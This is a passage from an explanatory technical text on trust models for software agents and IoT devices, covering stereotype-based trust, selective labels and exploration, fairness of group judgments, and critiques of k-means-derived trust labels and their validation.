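The trust estimate for Birch is 0.75 × 0.79 + 0.25 × 0.33, or 0.67. Liu, Datta and Rzadca also tried averaging the counts before applying the beta formula. The averages are 7.75 good and 2.25 bad dealings, so the estimate is 8.75/12, or 0.73. This method favours the larger group more strongly because the group's size affects both its weight and its counts.

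The weights reflect how often the agent has dealt with each group, so they can give too little weight to a rarely met but far more informative group. A narrower group of new battery specialists would describe Birch better, but the agent may have dealt with only one or two of them.

An extended version, d-StereoTrust, also uses other agents' reports. It divides each group into members who mostly treated the agent well and members who mostly did not, then asks the good members what share of their own dealings with the stranger succeeded. The model weights each subgroup by the inverse of the difference between its success rate with the agent and the stranger's reported success rate. Suppose the good members succeeded in 90% of their dealings with the agent and the bad ones in 30%, and the good members report 80% for the stranger. The differences are 0.1 and 0.5, which give weights of 10 and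 2, so the good subgroup counts for 10/12 of the group's estimate.

### Testing StereoTrust on Epinions

Liu, Datta and Rzadca tested both versions on the review site Epinions, using data on 5,215 members and about five million ratings of their reviews. They treated each rating as a transaction between the rater and the reviewer, which succeeded if the rating was "very helpful" or "most helpful". They grouped members by product category, so a member who reviewed or rated jazz albums belonged to the jazz group. Twenty members judged 150 others, and the researchers compared each estimate with the average rating of the judged member's reviews.

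| Method | Average error (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| d-StereoTrust | 0.051 |
| StereoTrust | 0.101 |
| Good and bad partners, without categories | 0.125 |
| Average of reports from good members | 0.129 |

The researchers describe the basic model's fit as poor. More than 91% of the ratings were in the top two levels, so most members had met few bad reviewers and had no basis for a negative stereotype. The model therefore rated weak reviewers too highly. The results do not include a baseline that gives every reviewer the same high score, which might have done well because most ratings were so high.

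The extended version halved the error, but its reports came from the same kind of ratings that the researchers averaged to get the "true" score, so they amounted to a sample of the answer. The methods without categories also used such reports and had more than twice the extended version's error, so the categories did contribute to its accuracy.

In a simulated community of 200 agents, 40% of them dishonest, StereoTrust's average error was 0.13 for honest agents and 0.26 for dishonest ones, the ones a trustor most needs to identify. These errors occurred under favourable conditions, because honest and dishonest agents in the simulation wrote mostly about different products. No model of this kind can work when agents' features are unrelated to their honesty.

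### Stereotypes as a starting point

A stereotype need not be the final estimate. In the approach that Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2010), in *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations through Stereotypes*, developed for multi-agent systems, agents generalize from the partners they know and use the result to fill in for missing evidence about a new one. Their agents learn a tree that predicts a partner's trust score from visible features. The prediction $a$ then enters the ordinary trust formula, where $r$ and $s$ are the agent's good and bad dealings with that partner:

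$$\text{trust}=\frac{r}{r+s+2}+\frac{2}{r+s+2}\,a$$

If $a$ is 0.5, this is the beta estimate. If the stereotype predicts 0.3, a stranger starts at 0.3, rises to 0.53 after one good dealing and reaches 0.86 after eight, compared with 0.90 for a partner who started at 0.5. The stereotype has as much influence as two past dealings, so a fair amount of direct experience outweighs it. Burnett and colleagues found in simulations that stereotypes improved on existing trust models when direct experience and reports were scarce.

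Agents can also share stereotypes with each other. *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013) calls this stereotypical reputation, and also uses stereotypes to detect bias in the opinions agents receive. For example, if a witness's low ratings all concern one kind of seller, the agent can learn to correct for this bias.

### Ten sellers and six labels

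All these methods learn only from sellers the agent has tried. Statisticians call this the selective-label problem because the agent's own decisions determine which cases get labels.

Suppose ten sellers offer the agent a battery, one after another. Five are private sellers and five are shops, and four in each group would deliver. IBM Research (2021) gives a simple payoff for such decisions. If a good battery is worth 1 and buying costs $c$, a good purchase brings $1-c$, a bad one $-c$, and refusing 0. With $c = 0.4$, the agent buys whenever its beta estimate for the seller's group is above 0.4.

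| Seller | Group | Would deliver? | Group estimate | Agent buys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private | No | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | Shop | Yes | 0.50 | Yes |
| 3 | Private | Yes | 0.33 | No |
| 4 | Shop | Yes | 0.67 | Yes |
| 5 | Private | Yes | 0.33 | No |
| 6 | Shop | No | 0.75 | Yes |
| 7 | Private | Yes | 0.33 | No |
| 8 | Shop | Yes | 0.60 | Yes |
| 9 | Private | Yes | 0.33 | No |
| 10 | Shop | Yes | 0.67 | Yes |

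The agent ends up estimating reliability at 0.71 for shops and 0.33 for private sellers, although the two groups are equally reliable. It gained 1.6 from its six purchases but would have gained 4.0 by buying from all ten sellers. It can't detect the mistake from its own records, because the rule "shops deliver and private sellers don't" matches five of its six labels, even though it is right about only five of the ten sellers.

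The error lasts because an agent that underrates private sellers doesn't buy from them, so it gets no evidence to correct its estimate. If it had overrated them, it would have bought from them, received some dead batteries and lowered its estimate.

An agent can come to underrate a group without a bad first experience. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) simulated agents that chose 40 times among four groups, each of which helped 90% of the time. The agents used Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a random value from each group's beta curve and picks the group with the highest value. When the first group helped, its estimated chance of helping rose from 0.5 to 0.67. This made it the most likely choice in the next round, and each further success raised its estimate again. The agents ended up dealing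 mostly with one group and rating the others as worse. Agents that chose at random rated all four more accurately. In two online experiments with 2,404 adults, people who chose among four fictional groups formed similar false impressions.

Language models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a similar task with invented groups that did not differ. The models came to assign different groups to different jobs. Their allocations were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models did worse.

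### Paying to find out

The usual remedy is exploration, or dealing with some partners that look like bad choices in order to learn about them. In the ten-seller example, one trial with seller 3 would have raised the estimate for private sellers to 0.5, and the agent would then have bought from the other three as well.

The agent could have justified that trial even by its own pessimistic estimate. It expects to lose about 0.07 (0.4 − 0.33) on the purchase, but the purchase has a one-in-three chance of success, which would raise the estimate to 0.5 and make each later private seller worth 0.1 on average. The trial is worthwhile if the agent expects more than two further private sellers, and three remained.

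The general problem is to choose decisions $a_t$ (1 to accept, 0 to refuse) that maximize the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t a_t\,(y_t-c)$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the partner delivers and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future deals matter. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, proved that when the decision-maker ignores individual features, the best policy is a threshold that gets stricter as labels accumulate. The agent should be generous early on, when each outcome teaches it a lot, and more demanding later.

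If the private sellers had all been cheats, the shopper would have lost 0.4 on each trial. Other buyers would have benefited from the lesson without sharing the loss. Player and Griffiths argue in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Trust and Stereotype Assessment* that designers therefore can't rely on self-interested agents to explore. A marketplace has a better reason to pay for trial orders, since it can use the results for every later customer.

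Player and Griffiths propose a method that needs no exploration. The agent applies a stereotype only if it has dealt with enough partners who resemble the stranger. In their experiments a cluster needed about three past partners, so the agent's one bad deal with a private seller would not have counted. The agent would have gone back to the neutral 0.5 and bought from seller 3.

The test used 20 trustors and 80 trustees of five types, and a trustee's type determined its behavior and most of its visible features. The method made first estimates of strangers more accurate and raised the average benefit from dealings. It keeps agents from applying stereotypes based on very little evidence. It would not help an agent whose first three private sellers all cheated, because that agent would have enough evidence to apply the stereotype and would stop collecting more.

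### Judging a seller by its group

Group estimates can be statistically sound. Suppose an agent has bought from 200 private sellers and 200 shops, all picked at random, and 60% of the private sellers delivered, compared with 90% of the shops. If the agent knows nothing else about a new private seller, its best estimate of the chance that this seller will deliver is 60%.

Few agents have enough evidence to judge a group of strangers reliably. Liu, Datta and Rzadca suggest that an agent should share a stereotype only after a minimum number of dealings with the group, which it can calculate from a statistical bound. The usual bound requires about 185 dealings for 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. The dealings must also be representative, which they aren't if the agent stopped buying from private sellers after a bad start. If the marketplace later starts checking private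 sellers' identities, the old record may no longer describe the new ones.

People also tend to exaggerate real differences between groups. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic research, describes a model in which people see a trait as typical of a group when it is more common there than in a comparison group. If 5% of private sellers cheat and 1% of shops do, a designer may come to think of private sellers as cheats although 95% are honest. A classifier trained on representative outcomes would not make this mistake, but a person who writes the group rules by hand could.

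Even an accurate group estimate can be unfair to individuals. In the example with 200 of each, an agent that buys only from shops refuses every private seller, although six in ten are honest. The honest ones lose sales because of what other people did, and their good conduct doesn't help them because nobody buys from them and sees it.

How objectionable this is depends partly on the feature. Sellers can choose their prices and improve their delivery times, but they can't change where they were born. Liu, Tredan and Datta list the seller's age, gender and country among the possible features, and Liu, Datta and Rzadca give "women from country A" as an example group. Both papers treat such features as a matter of accuracy and don't discuss whether using them is fair to the people judged. Leaving these features out is a sensible first step, though a classifier can partly reconstruct them from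 others, such as a seller's location or goods.

Group judgments can also create the behavior they predict. Şensoy (2014) found that in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect (exploit the other), one player's stereotypical bias was enough to give the other a reason to defect. Similarly, a private seller who expects distrust however well it behaves has less to lose by cheating. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) describes how later generations can then observe the stereotyped behavior and conclude that the expectation was right. An agent trained on such records would find a real difference in outcomes between groups, but its data would not show that distrust had helped to produce it.

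The formula from Burnett and colleagues is a partial remedy, because it gives a stereotype the weight of only two dealings, so a seller's own record soon outweighs it. But the seller must first get those dealings, and one rule that Player and Griffiths propose for strangers makes this harder for some sellers. An agent that lacks suitable past data compares the stranger's features with its own, and if they are similar enough, it assumes that the stranger will behave as it does. This was reasonable in their simulation, where agents of the same type behaved alike. In a real market, an honest agent using this rule would give sellers who resemble it a high starting estimate and everyone else 0.5. If it always chose the seller with the highest estimate, the others might never get a first sale.

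## Can clustering supply trust labels that nobody has given?

A shopper's agent that has bought from thirty sellers has thirty outcomes to learn from, but many networks have no such record. When one phone passes a message to another, or a sensor reports a temperature, nobody writes down whether the device did its job, and people don't put devices on trust lists. Researchers who want to train a trust classifier on such data often use cluster-derived labels, which they get by sorting the cases into groups and labeling one group "trustworthy".

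### How conference phones got their labels

*Machine Learning based Trust Computational Model for IoT Services* (Jayasinghe, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that many later papers follow. The Internet of Things (IoT) is the network of everyday devices that exchange data, such as cars, meters and watches. The researchers found no suitable data from IoT devices, so they used logs from phones at SIGCOMM 2009, a conference on computer networks. The logs cover 76 phones and 18,226 interactions, and include friendships, interest groups and messages, but they don't record which phones were reliable.

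For each pair of phones, a trustor $i$ and a trustee $j$, the researchers computed five features between 0 and 1.

| Feature | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Co-work | $g_{ij}/g_j$ | Share of $j$'s group messages that also involved $i$ |
| Cooperativeness, frequency and duration | $\sum_m \frac{c_m}{t_m}E(p_m)$ | How much of $j$'s activity went to $i$, and how evenly the two contributed |
| Reward | $\frac{n-b}{n}\,e^{-b/n}$ | Share of dealings that went well, with an extra penalty for failures |
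| Mutuality and centrality | $f_{ij}/f_j$ | Share of $j$'s friends who are also $i$'s friends |
| Community of interest | $v_{ij}/v_j$ | Share of $j$'s interest groups that $i$ also belongs to |

In the second row, $c_m$ is the length of the $m$-th successful interaction and $t_m$ is the total length of $j$'s interactions. The function $E(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ reaches its maximum of 1 when each side contributes half. In the third row, $n$ is the number of interactions and $b$ is the number that failed or looked suspicious.

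Suppose Ivo's phone is evaluating Jun's. Jun's phone sent ten group messages and Ivo's took part in four, so co-work is 0.4. Five of Jun's 20 friends are also Ivo's, which gives 0.25, and Ivo belongs to two of Jun's four interest groups, which gives 0.5. Two of the phones' ten interactions failed, so the reward is 0.8 × $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.65. If each of the eight successful interactions took up 5% of the activity of Jun's phone, with both sides contributing equally, the second feature is 8 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.4.

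The reward is the only feature that directly penalizes bad interactions. The others mostly measure how much two phones interact. Jayasinghe and colleagues reason that frequent and long interactions build trust, which is plausible if trust means the trustor's belief. But the frequency and length of interactions are a much weaker guide to whether the trustee behaves well.

The feature called "mutuality and centrality" measures the share of common friends, not centrality in the usual sense. The researchers divided the number of common friends by the trustee's number of friends so that a well-connected phone would have no advantage over a newcomer, but this removes the prominence that centrality is supposed to capture. They dropped a sixth feature, physical closeness, because everyone at the conference was close together.

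They then grouped the pairs with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that works as follows.

1. Choose a number of clusters, $k$, and place $k$ centres at random.
2. Assign each case to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.

The algorithm tries to make the cost, the total squared distance from each case $x_i$ to its centre $\mu_{c(i)}$, as small as possible:

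$$J=\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

Adding clusters can always lower the cost, which reaches zero when every case has its own cluster. Jayasinghe and colleagues therefore tried one to five clusters and used the elbow rule, which picks the number beyond which another cluster lowers the cost only slightly. For some pairs of features this gave three clusters, and they called the middle one "neutral".

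In the last step, the researchers named the clusters. Because 0 stood for untrustworthy and 1 for trustworthy on every feature, they called the cluster nearest the origin, where all features are 0, "untrustworthy". The algorithm would have found the same groups if they had swapped the names.

To use all five features, the researchers first compressed them into two with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces features with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. This makes the naming rule hard to justify. PCA requires the two sets of weights to be at right angles, so if one sum adds up all the features, the other must subtract some of them from the rest. A low value on the second sum then means that the subtracted features are high relative to the others, which is neither good nor bad.

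Finally, the researchers used the labels to train a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved boundary. They trained it on 4,620 pairs and used the other 1,156 to choose its settings.

### Scoring the classifier against its own clusters

Jayasinghe and colleagues compared the SVM with logistic regression and with the older method they hoped to replace, a linear rule that adds up the features with fixed weights.

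| | SVM | Linear rule | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "trustworthy", answer "trustworthy" | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Label "untrustworthy", answer "trustworthy" | 12 | 2 | 19 |
| Label "trustworthy", answer "untrustworthy" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Label "untrustworthy", answer "untrustworthy" | 2,862 | 2,874 | 2,855 |
| Precision | 89.7% | 98.1% | 84.7% |
| Recall | 100% | 98.1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.946 | 0.981 | 0.917 |

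The linear rule made 4 errors to the SVM's 12 and has the better F1, although the paper stresses recall, where the SVM leads by about two percentage points. The researchers explain that the linear rule used weights from the clustering, which they say would be hard to find otherwise.

That explanation is reasonable and applies to the whole table. The SVM learned from the k-means labels, the linear rule used k-means weights, and the table shows how often each method agreed with k-means, so none of the scores measures whether a phone was trustworthy.

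Even as measures of agreement, the scores are less impressive than they look. Of the SVM's 2,979 cases, 2,874 were labeled untrustworthy, so a program that always gave that answer would match 96.5% of the labels. Some researchers prefer balanced accuracy for such unequal classes, as Wang and colleagues did for the Bitcoin ratings in *LLM4Trust*. By that measure, the program that always answers "untrustworthy" would score 50%, the SVM 99.8% and the linear rule 99.0%. The SVM is ahead again, so the ranking of the methods depends on the measure.

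The counts also don't fit the described experiment. The results cover about 2,980 scored cases, but only 1,156 were held back for testing, so if the cases came from the same data, the SVM had trained on at least 1,800 of them. The linear rule's column adds up to 2,983 cases with 107 labelled trustworthy, while the other two columns each add up to 2,979 with 105, so the three methods were not tested on exactly the same cases.

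The paper's count of 5,776 pairs is also strange, because it equals 76 × 76 and so includes each phone paired with itself. A phone shares all its friends and interest groups with itself, so if features were computed for these 76 self-pairs, they would score 1 on both and probably be classed as trustworthy. About half of all pairs were scored, which would include some 39 self-pairs, so perhaps a third of the 105 "trustworthy" cases were phones paired with themselves.

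### Six agents and three right labels

A small example shows how labels of this kind can go wrong. Suppose a shopper's agent knows, for each of six sellers, how much the two have interacted (contact) and what share of their dealings went well (success). Four of the sellers are honest and two are cheats, but nobody has recorded this.

| Seller | Contact | Success | Actual conduct | Cluster-derived label |
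|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 0.9 | 0.9 | Honest | Trustworthy |
| Fir | 0.8 | 0.95 | Honest | Trustworthy |
| Hazel | 0.1 | 0.9 | Honest | Untrustworthy |
| Linden | 0.15 | 0.95 | Honest | Untrustworthy |
| Rowan | 0.9 | 0.5 | Cheat | Trustworthy |
| Yew | 0.1 | 0.5 | Cheat | Untrustworthy |

With two clusters, k-means groups Elm and Fir with Rowan, and Hazel and Linden with Yew. The centres are at (0.87, 0.78) and (0.12, 0.78), so the boundary is halfway between them, at a contact of 0.49. Success doesn't affect the grouping because it is the same at both centres. The low-contact group is nearer the origin, so the naming rule labels it untrustworthy. Three of the six labels are right, as many as random guessing would get on average.

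A classifier trained on these labels will learn to label a seller trustworthy when contact is above 0.49. It matches all six labels, so its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all 100%. Testing on new cases doesn't reveal the problem either. A seventh seller with a contact of 0.2 and a perfect success record falls in the low-contact cluster, and the classifier also labels it untrustworthy.

The beta estimate gives a stranger a neutral 0.5, but the clustering method labels the stranger untrustworthy because of the same lack of contact.

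The algorithm is working correctly. Splitting the sellers by contact gives a k-means objective of 0.25, and splitting them by conduct gives 0.85, because contact varies more than success does. K-means can reach the right split if it happens to start with Elm and Rowan as its centres, and it will then stay there. But the usual practice is to run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest objective, which here discards the right split.

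The result also depends on the scale of each feature. If success ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the k-means objective would be 0.86 for the split by conduct and 0.98 for the split by contact. K-means would then choose the split by conduct, and all six labels would be right. Jayasinghe and colleagues recommended their method partly because nobody has to choose weights for the features. But in k-means a feature's scale acts as its weight, so leaving every feature on a scale from 0 to 1 is also a choice of weights. Without true labels, the agent cannot tell which scale is right.

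Using more clusters would group the sellers better but would not help decide which clusters to trust. The lowest values of the clustering objective for one, two, three and four clusters are 1.10, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.01, so the elbow rule would choose two. Four clusters would separate honest sellers from cheats perfectly, with Elm and Fir in one, Hazel and Linden in another, and Rowan and Yew each in their own. But Rowan, a cheat, is 1.03 from the origin, while the centre of Hazel and Linden's cluster is 0.93 from it. Any rule that accepts clusters beyond a certain distance from the origin must accept Rowan if it accepts these two honest sellers.

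### The recipe after 2018

Several later papers used the same 76 phones. In *Towards a Machine Learning-driven Trust Evaluation Model for Social Internet of Things*, Sagar, Mahmood and colleagues (2020) labelled the pairs with k-means and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its accuracy was 98.8%. The Social Internet of Things is the idea that devices form relationships with each other as people do.

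Their model includes a feature for cooperativeness, which reuses the function $E$ from the 2018 paper. In that paper, $p$ described how evenly two phones contributed, but in the 2020 model it is the share of interactions that succeeded. A partner that always succeeds therefore scores 0, the same as one that always fails. One that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that succeeds half the time gets the top score of 1. Of the six sellers above, the two cheats would look the most cooperative. The flaw did little harm to the agreement with k-means, because the forest gave the feature only 3% of the total weight and gave 61% to the share of group messages that two phones had in common. But the only feature based on outcomes gave reliable partners lower scores the more often they succeeded, and the 98.8% accuracy did not reveal this.

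*Trust Computational Heuristic for Social Internet of Things* (Sagar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, reached 98.7% with three clusters and a slightly different set of features. Shared interest groups got the largest weight, 47%. The researchers' explanation is that devices in the same group tend to be more trustworthy. The weights can't support that, because they show which features separate the clusters, and the researchers had already decided that the cluster with few shared groups was untrustworthy.

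The same model then used recommendations from other phones, which overrode a phone's own verdict only if at least 70% of them disagreed with it. Accuracy fell to 89.7%. The researchers attributed the drop to pairs with no history, whose trust values were too high at first. However, if accuracy was still measured against the k-means labels, correcting a wrong label would count as an error, so the drop does not show whether the recommendations made the verdicts better or worse.

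Siddiqui, Mahmood and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Machine Learning Driven Trust Management Heuristic*, treated the conference phones as vehicles that send each other road-safety messages. They computed the share of messages delivered, familiarity, and the freshness and frequency of interactions, and used unsupervised learning to obtain what they call the "ground truth". Two of their classifiers then had a perfect F1 of 1. They describe the 76 nodes as a mix of honest and dishonest ones, but that distinction comes from the clustering. The perfect score shows that a classifier can learn the boundary between the clusters, which is expected because clustering algorithms look for groups that a boundary can separate.

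The origin of such labels is easily lost when one paper summarizes another. *MESMERIC* (Wang, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), which presents another trust model for vehicles, summarizes the 2018 model and the one with recommendations as ways to separate trustworthy from untrustworthy interactions, without mentioning that the labels came from clusters. A reader of this summary would assume that somebody knew which interactions were trustworthy.

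Other researchers applied the idea to different networks. *Generative Adversarial Learning for Trusted and Secure Clustering* (2022) describes an underwater sensor network in which k-means labels the evidence about each sensor and an SVM learns from the labels. Shameer and Gnanaprasanambikai (2024), in *K-Means Clustering-Based Trust (KmeansT) Evaluation Mechanism for Detecting Blackhole Attacks*, used k-means to look for devices that drop the messages they should forward. Clustering suits this task better than it suits judging phones at a conference, because dropping messages is itself the misconduct and shows directly in the data.

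Multilayer perceptrons, a type of neural network, are now the most widely used machine-learning models for trust between devices in the Social Internet of Things, according to *Trust Attacks and Defense in the Social Internet of Things*, a review of studies from 2016 to 2025. They can learn more complicated boundaries than an SVM, but if their labels come from k-means, they will only reproduce its clusters more closely.

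Labels can also be circular without any clustering. In 2026, *Proximity-Based Trust Classification for Private and Public IoE Devices* presented a neural network for 16,216 devices labelled by a rule that combines proximity, length of interaction, similarity of device type and earlier trust. A network that reproduces this rule has learned what the rule's designer believed about trust.

Sagar's group later replaced cluster-derived labels with trust that people had declared. *Trust–SIoT* (Sagar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network on ratings that users of Advogato and Bitcoin-Alpha had given each other, which at least record somebody's judgement. These sites have no data on relationships between devices, so the researchers took that data from a dataset of devices in the Spanish city of Santander and merged the two networks. The merged data pairs a software developer's reputation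 with the relationships of an unrelated device, and there is no obvious reason why one should help to predict the other.

### A test with known bad data

In *IoT Data Trust Evaluation via Machine Learning*, Tadj, Arablouei and Dedeoğlu (2023) tested k-means followed by an SVM against labels that did not come from clustering. They call this the most common machine-learning approach to judging the trustworthiness of IoT data. They knew of no real dataset with true trust labels, so they made a labelled dataset themselves.

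They started with temperature readings from 54 sensors in the Intel Berkeley Research Lab. They treated these as trustworthy, except for obvious outliers at least three standard deviations from the mean. Then they produced untrustworthy readings in two ways. An existing method, called Drift, adds a growing error to the real readings until it reaches a limit, as a failing sensor might. Their own method, random walk infilling, is subtler:

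1. It takes one sensor's readings for a day and marks about ten evenly spaced points.
2. It replaces the readings between those points with a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a small random step.
3. It tilts each stretch so that its slope matches the original.

The result warms and cools at about the right times of day, but its details are invented.

The researchers described each two-hour window of readings by 17 features. Ten capture how quickly the readings fluctuate, and seven measure how closely they follow the readings of seven nearby sensors. For comparison, they computed features common in earlier work, based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence. These features ignore the order of the readings within a window.

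With either set of features and either kind of bad data, the SVM trained on k-means labels came within two percentage points of the accuracy of k-means alone. Both were much less accurate than the supervised models, which learned from the true labels. The best supervised model, a small neural network, reached 91% accuracy when trained on random-walk data.

Tadj and colleagues conclude that the SVM is redundant because it can only approximate the boundary that k-means has already drawn. They also explain that the boundary was in the wrong place because k-means works best on round groups of similar spread, and nobody had shown that trustworthy and untrustworthy data form such groups. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the Drift data lay mostly apart from the real readings, but much of the random-walk data was mixed in with them.

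The SVM result should carry over to most other data, since it follows from how the recipe works. The gap between clustering and supervised learning is evidence about this dataset only, which consists of sensor readings rather than data from agents. Neighbouring temperature sensors should report nearly the same thing, but one seller's honesty is weak evidence of a neighbouring seller's honesty. Sensors also don't choose how to treat different partners. And a computer program generated the bad readings, so the supervised models only had to recognize the traces that program left.

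Supervised models trained on Drift data also did badly on random-walk data, but those trained on random-walk data did well on Drift data. Random-walk data is more varied and includes something close to Drift as a special case. A classifier trained on made-up examples of cheating is therefore likely to miss kinds of cheating that the examples leave out.

The most useful result for someone with little labelled data comes from Tadj and colleagues, who used label propagation, a semi-supervised method that learns from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. It links each case to similar cases and spreads the known labels along the links until they stop changing. With only about 10% of the data labelled, it performed nearly as well as the supervised models.

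Two true labels can be enough to label all six sellers correctly, depending on which two sellers they belong to. Suppose the agent finds out that Elm is honest and Rowan is a cheat, and gives every other seller the label of whichever of the two it resembles more. All six labels are then right, because Elm and Rowan have the same contact and the agent can see by comparing them that success is what matters. If the agent had instead checked Hazel and Rowan, which differ in both features, it would have got only three right, no better than k-means.

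### When clustering works, and what else it can do

The main argument for clustering is that there may be no other source of labels. In *Unsupervised Learning for Trustworthy IoT*, Banerjee, Giannetsos and colleagues (2018) consider a system that collects readings from volunteers' phones and cannot verify them. They propose clustering a first batch of reports and training a classifier on the resulting labels. They argue that the classifier is useful because rerunning the clustering for every new report would take too long.

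That argument holds for DBSCAN, the algorithm they used, which looks for dense regions of points and has no simple rule for assigning a new point to a cluster. It doesn't apply to k-means, which simply assigns a new point to the cluster with the nearest centre.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the idea on simulated drivers who reported their speed. Honest reports averaged 16, with a standard deviation of 2, while up to 45% of the drivers worked together to send false reports around a different average. When the two averages were more than 15% apart, the clusters were almost perfect. With false averages of 17 to 18, accuracy was around 60% or higher, and when both kinds of report had the same distribution, it was no better than chance. The researchers point out that errors in this last case do little harm, since false reports that look like true ones hardly change the traffic estimate.

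This defence works for traffic because drivers lie about speed, which is also the feature the algorithm compares. The conference phones' features were mostly friendships and shared groups, so an unreliable phone with many friends could do a lot of harm and still look like the reliable ones.

The same study found that classifiers could be more accurate than the labels they were trained on. When at least 70% of the cluster labels were right, all four classifiers were right at least 85% of the time. This seems to contradict Tadj and colleagues, but the results probably differ because the label errors were of different kinds. If wrong labels are scattered at random, a classifier that draws a smooth boundary will still get many of those cases right. K-means makes errors that all lie on the wrong side of a clean line, as with Hazel and Linden, and nothing in the labels would lead a classifier to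 draw a different line.

Clustering can therefore supply usable labels when the features record the conduct in question, the difference between honest and dishonest conduct is the largest in the data, and someone has outside grounds for naming the groups. *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021), a survey that describes the 2018 recipe, similarly states that the clusters indicate trustworthiness if the features reasonably represent trust, a condition that is hard to check without labels.

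Honest behaviour may also form more than one group. *Detecting Unseen IoT Attacks with Calibrated Dual Evidence Under Low False-Positive Budget* explains that devices with different roles and operating states can produce quite different patterns of legitimate traffic. It also notes that methods that learn without examples of attacks produce evidence that something deviates from the usual pattern, not the probability that it is a particular attack. The same limit applies to trust, since a seller that stands apart from the others might be cheating or might just be the only one selling a certain product, such as antique radios.

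Evidence that behaviour is unusual can still be a good feature. *IOTTRUST*, a system for detecting network intrusions, normally uses the share of each address's past traffic that was malicious, which somebody has to label. Its designers replaced that share with scores from an isolation forest, an algorithm that rates a case as unusual if a few random cuts are enough to separate it from the rest. Accuracy stayed at 99.08%, and the false alarm rate rose only from 0.71% to 0.73%. The designers measured both against real attack labels, so the figures reflect how well the system detects attacks. The replacement still relied partly on labels, because the designers told the algorithm to expect 22% of the traffic to be malicious, a figure taken from the labelled data.

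Clusters of trustors are also useful, and none of them needs to be labeled trustworthy. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) uses k-means to group people by how their trust in an autonomous system rises and falls. The group that a new person resembles then gives a first estimate of how that person's trust will change.

A marketplace could similarly use clusters to decide which sellers to check. It would group its sellers, place test orders with a few in each group, and label the groups according to what arrived. Some recent methods in other fields follow this order. *scSemiPLC*, a 2025 method for identifying cell types, places its first cluster centres at the averages of cells whose type biologists already know, then estimates how reliable each derived label is.

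*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) estimates the reliability of labels that language models assign to the nodes of a network, separately for each cluster. This is sensible because clusters can be very mixed. In one cluster of 388 nodes, only 43% belonged to the most common class, and the method gave the labels a low reliability of 0.31. In a cluster from another network, 52% belonged to the most common class, but the method still rated the labels for one class at 0.74, so some labels in a mixed cluster can still be useful.

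With the six sellers, the agent could ask for four clusters and make one test purchase from each. Those four purchases would label all six sellers correctly, and the agent would no longer need to assume anything about the origin. The saving is small here, but in a marketplace with 4,000 sellers in four equally pure groups, the agent would also need only four test purchases to label them all, plus however many more it takes to check that the groups are pure.

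## How can a trust classifier be tested when true labels are few?

A marketplace with a handful of test purchases and thousands of doubtful labels can still train a classifier and calculate its accuracy, but it is hard to work out what that accuracy means. Social scientists have a similar problem with intelligence and political ideology, which they can't observe directly either, and they have developed ways to check whether their measures capture what they are meant to.

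### Does the score measure what its name says?

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use "construct" for something that researchers can't observe and have to infer from things they can. Trustworthiness is a construct in this sense. Construct validity is how well a number measures the construct it is named after. A seller's trust score has high validity if it tracks how reliably the seller does what buyers expect, and low validity if it mainly tracks something else, such as popularity.

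Jacobs and Wallach describe American hospitals that offer extra help to patients with complex health problems. The hospitals choose these patients with models that predict future costs, assuming that the neediest patients cost the most. But Black patients had cost less in the past than white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem. Refund rates have the same weakness when they are used to label sellers.

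Reliability means that similar inputs give similar outputs. A model of teacher effectiveness gave one New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so the model was unreliable. A reliable score can still be invalid. For example, a ranking of sellers by number of sales hardly changes from week to week, but it is a poor measure of their honesty.

Collecting more data reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Averaging many careful measurements of people's heights gets close to their true average height, but averaging the heights they claim on dating sites doesn't, because people exaggerate. A thousand more five-star ratings from buyers who can't recognize a refurbished battery would make Arden's score more stable but no more accurate.

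Jacobs and Wallach describe one check of reliability and seven aspects of validity. For a trust score, they could look like this.

| Check | Question about the trust score | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the score stay the same while the seller's conduct does? | A seller drops from 0.9 to 0.2 in an ordinary week |
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Known cheats rank near the top |
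| Content validity | Do the inputs cover what trustworthiness involves, and nothing else? | Every feature counts messages |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with a measure that has already proved sound? | Sellers who passed test purchases score badly |
| Discriminant validity | Does the score follow some other quantity too closely? | The score rises and falls with the number of sales |
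| Predictive validity | Does the score predict related facts that it was not built from? | High scorers get as many fraud complaints as low scorers |
| Hypothesis validity | Does the score fit what researchers have good reason to believe? | Sellers about to leave the market score as well as anyone |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the score? | Honest newcomers never make a first sale |

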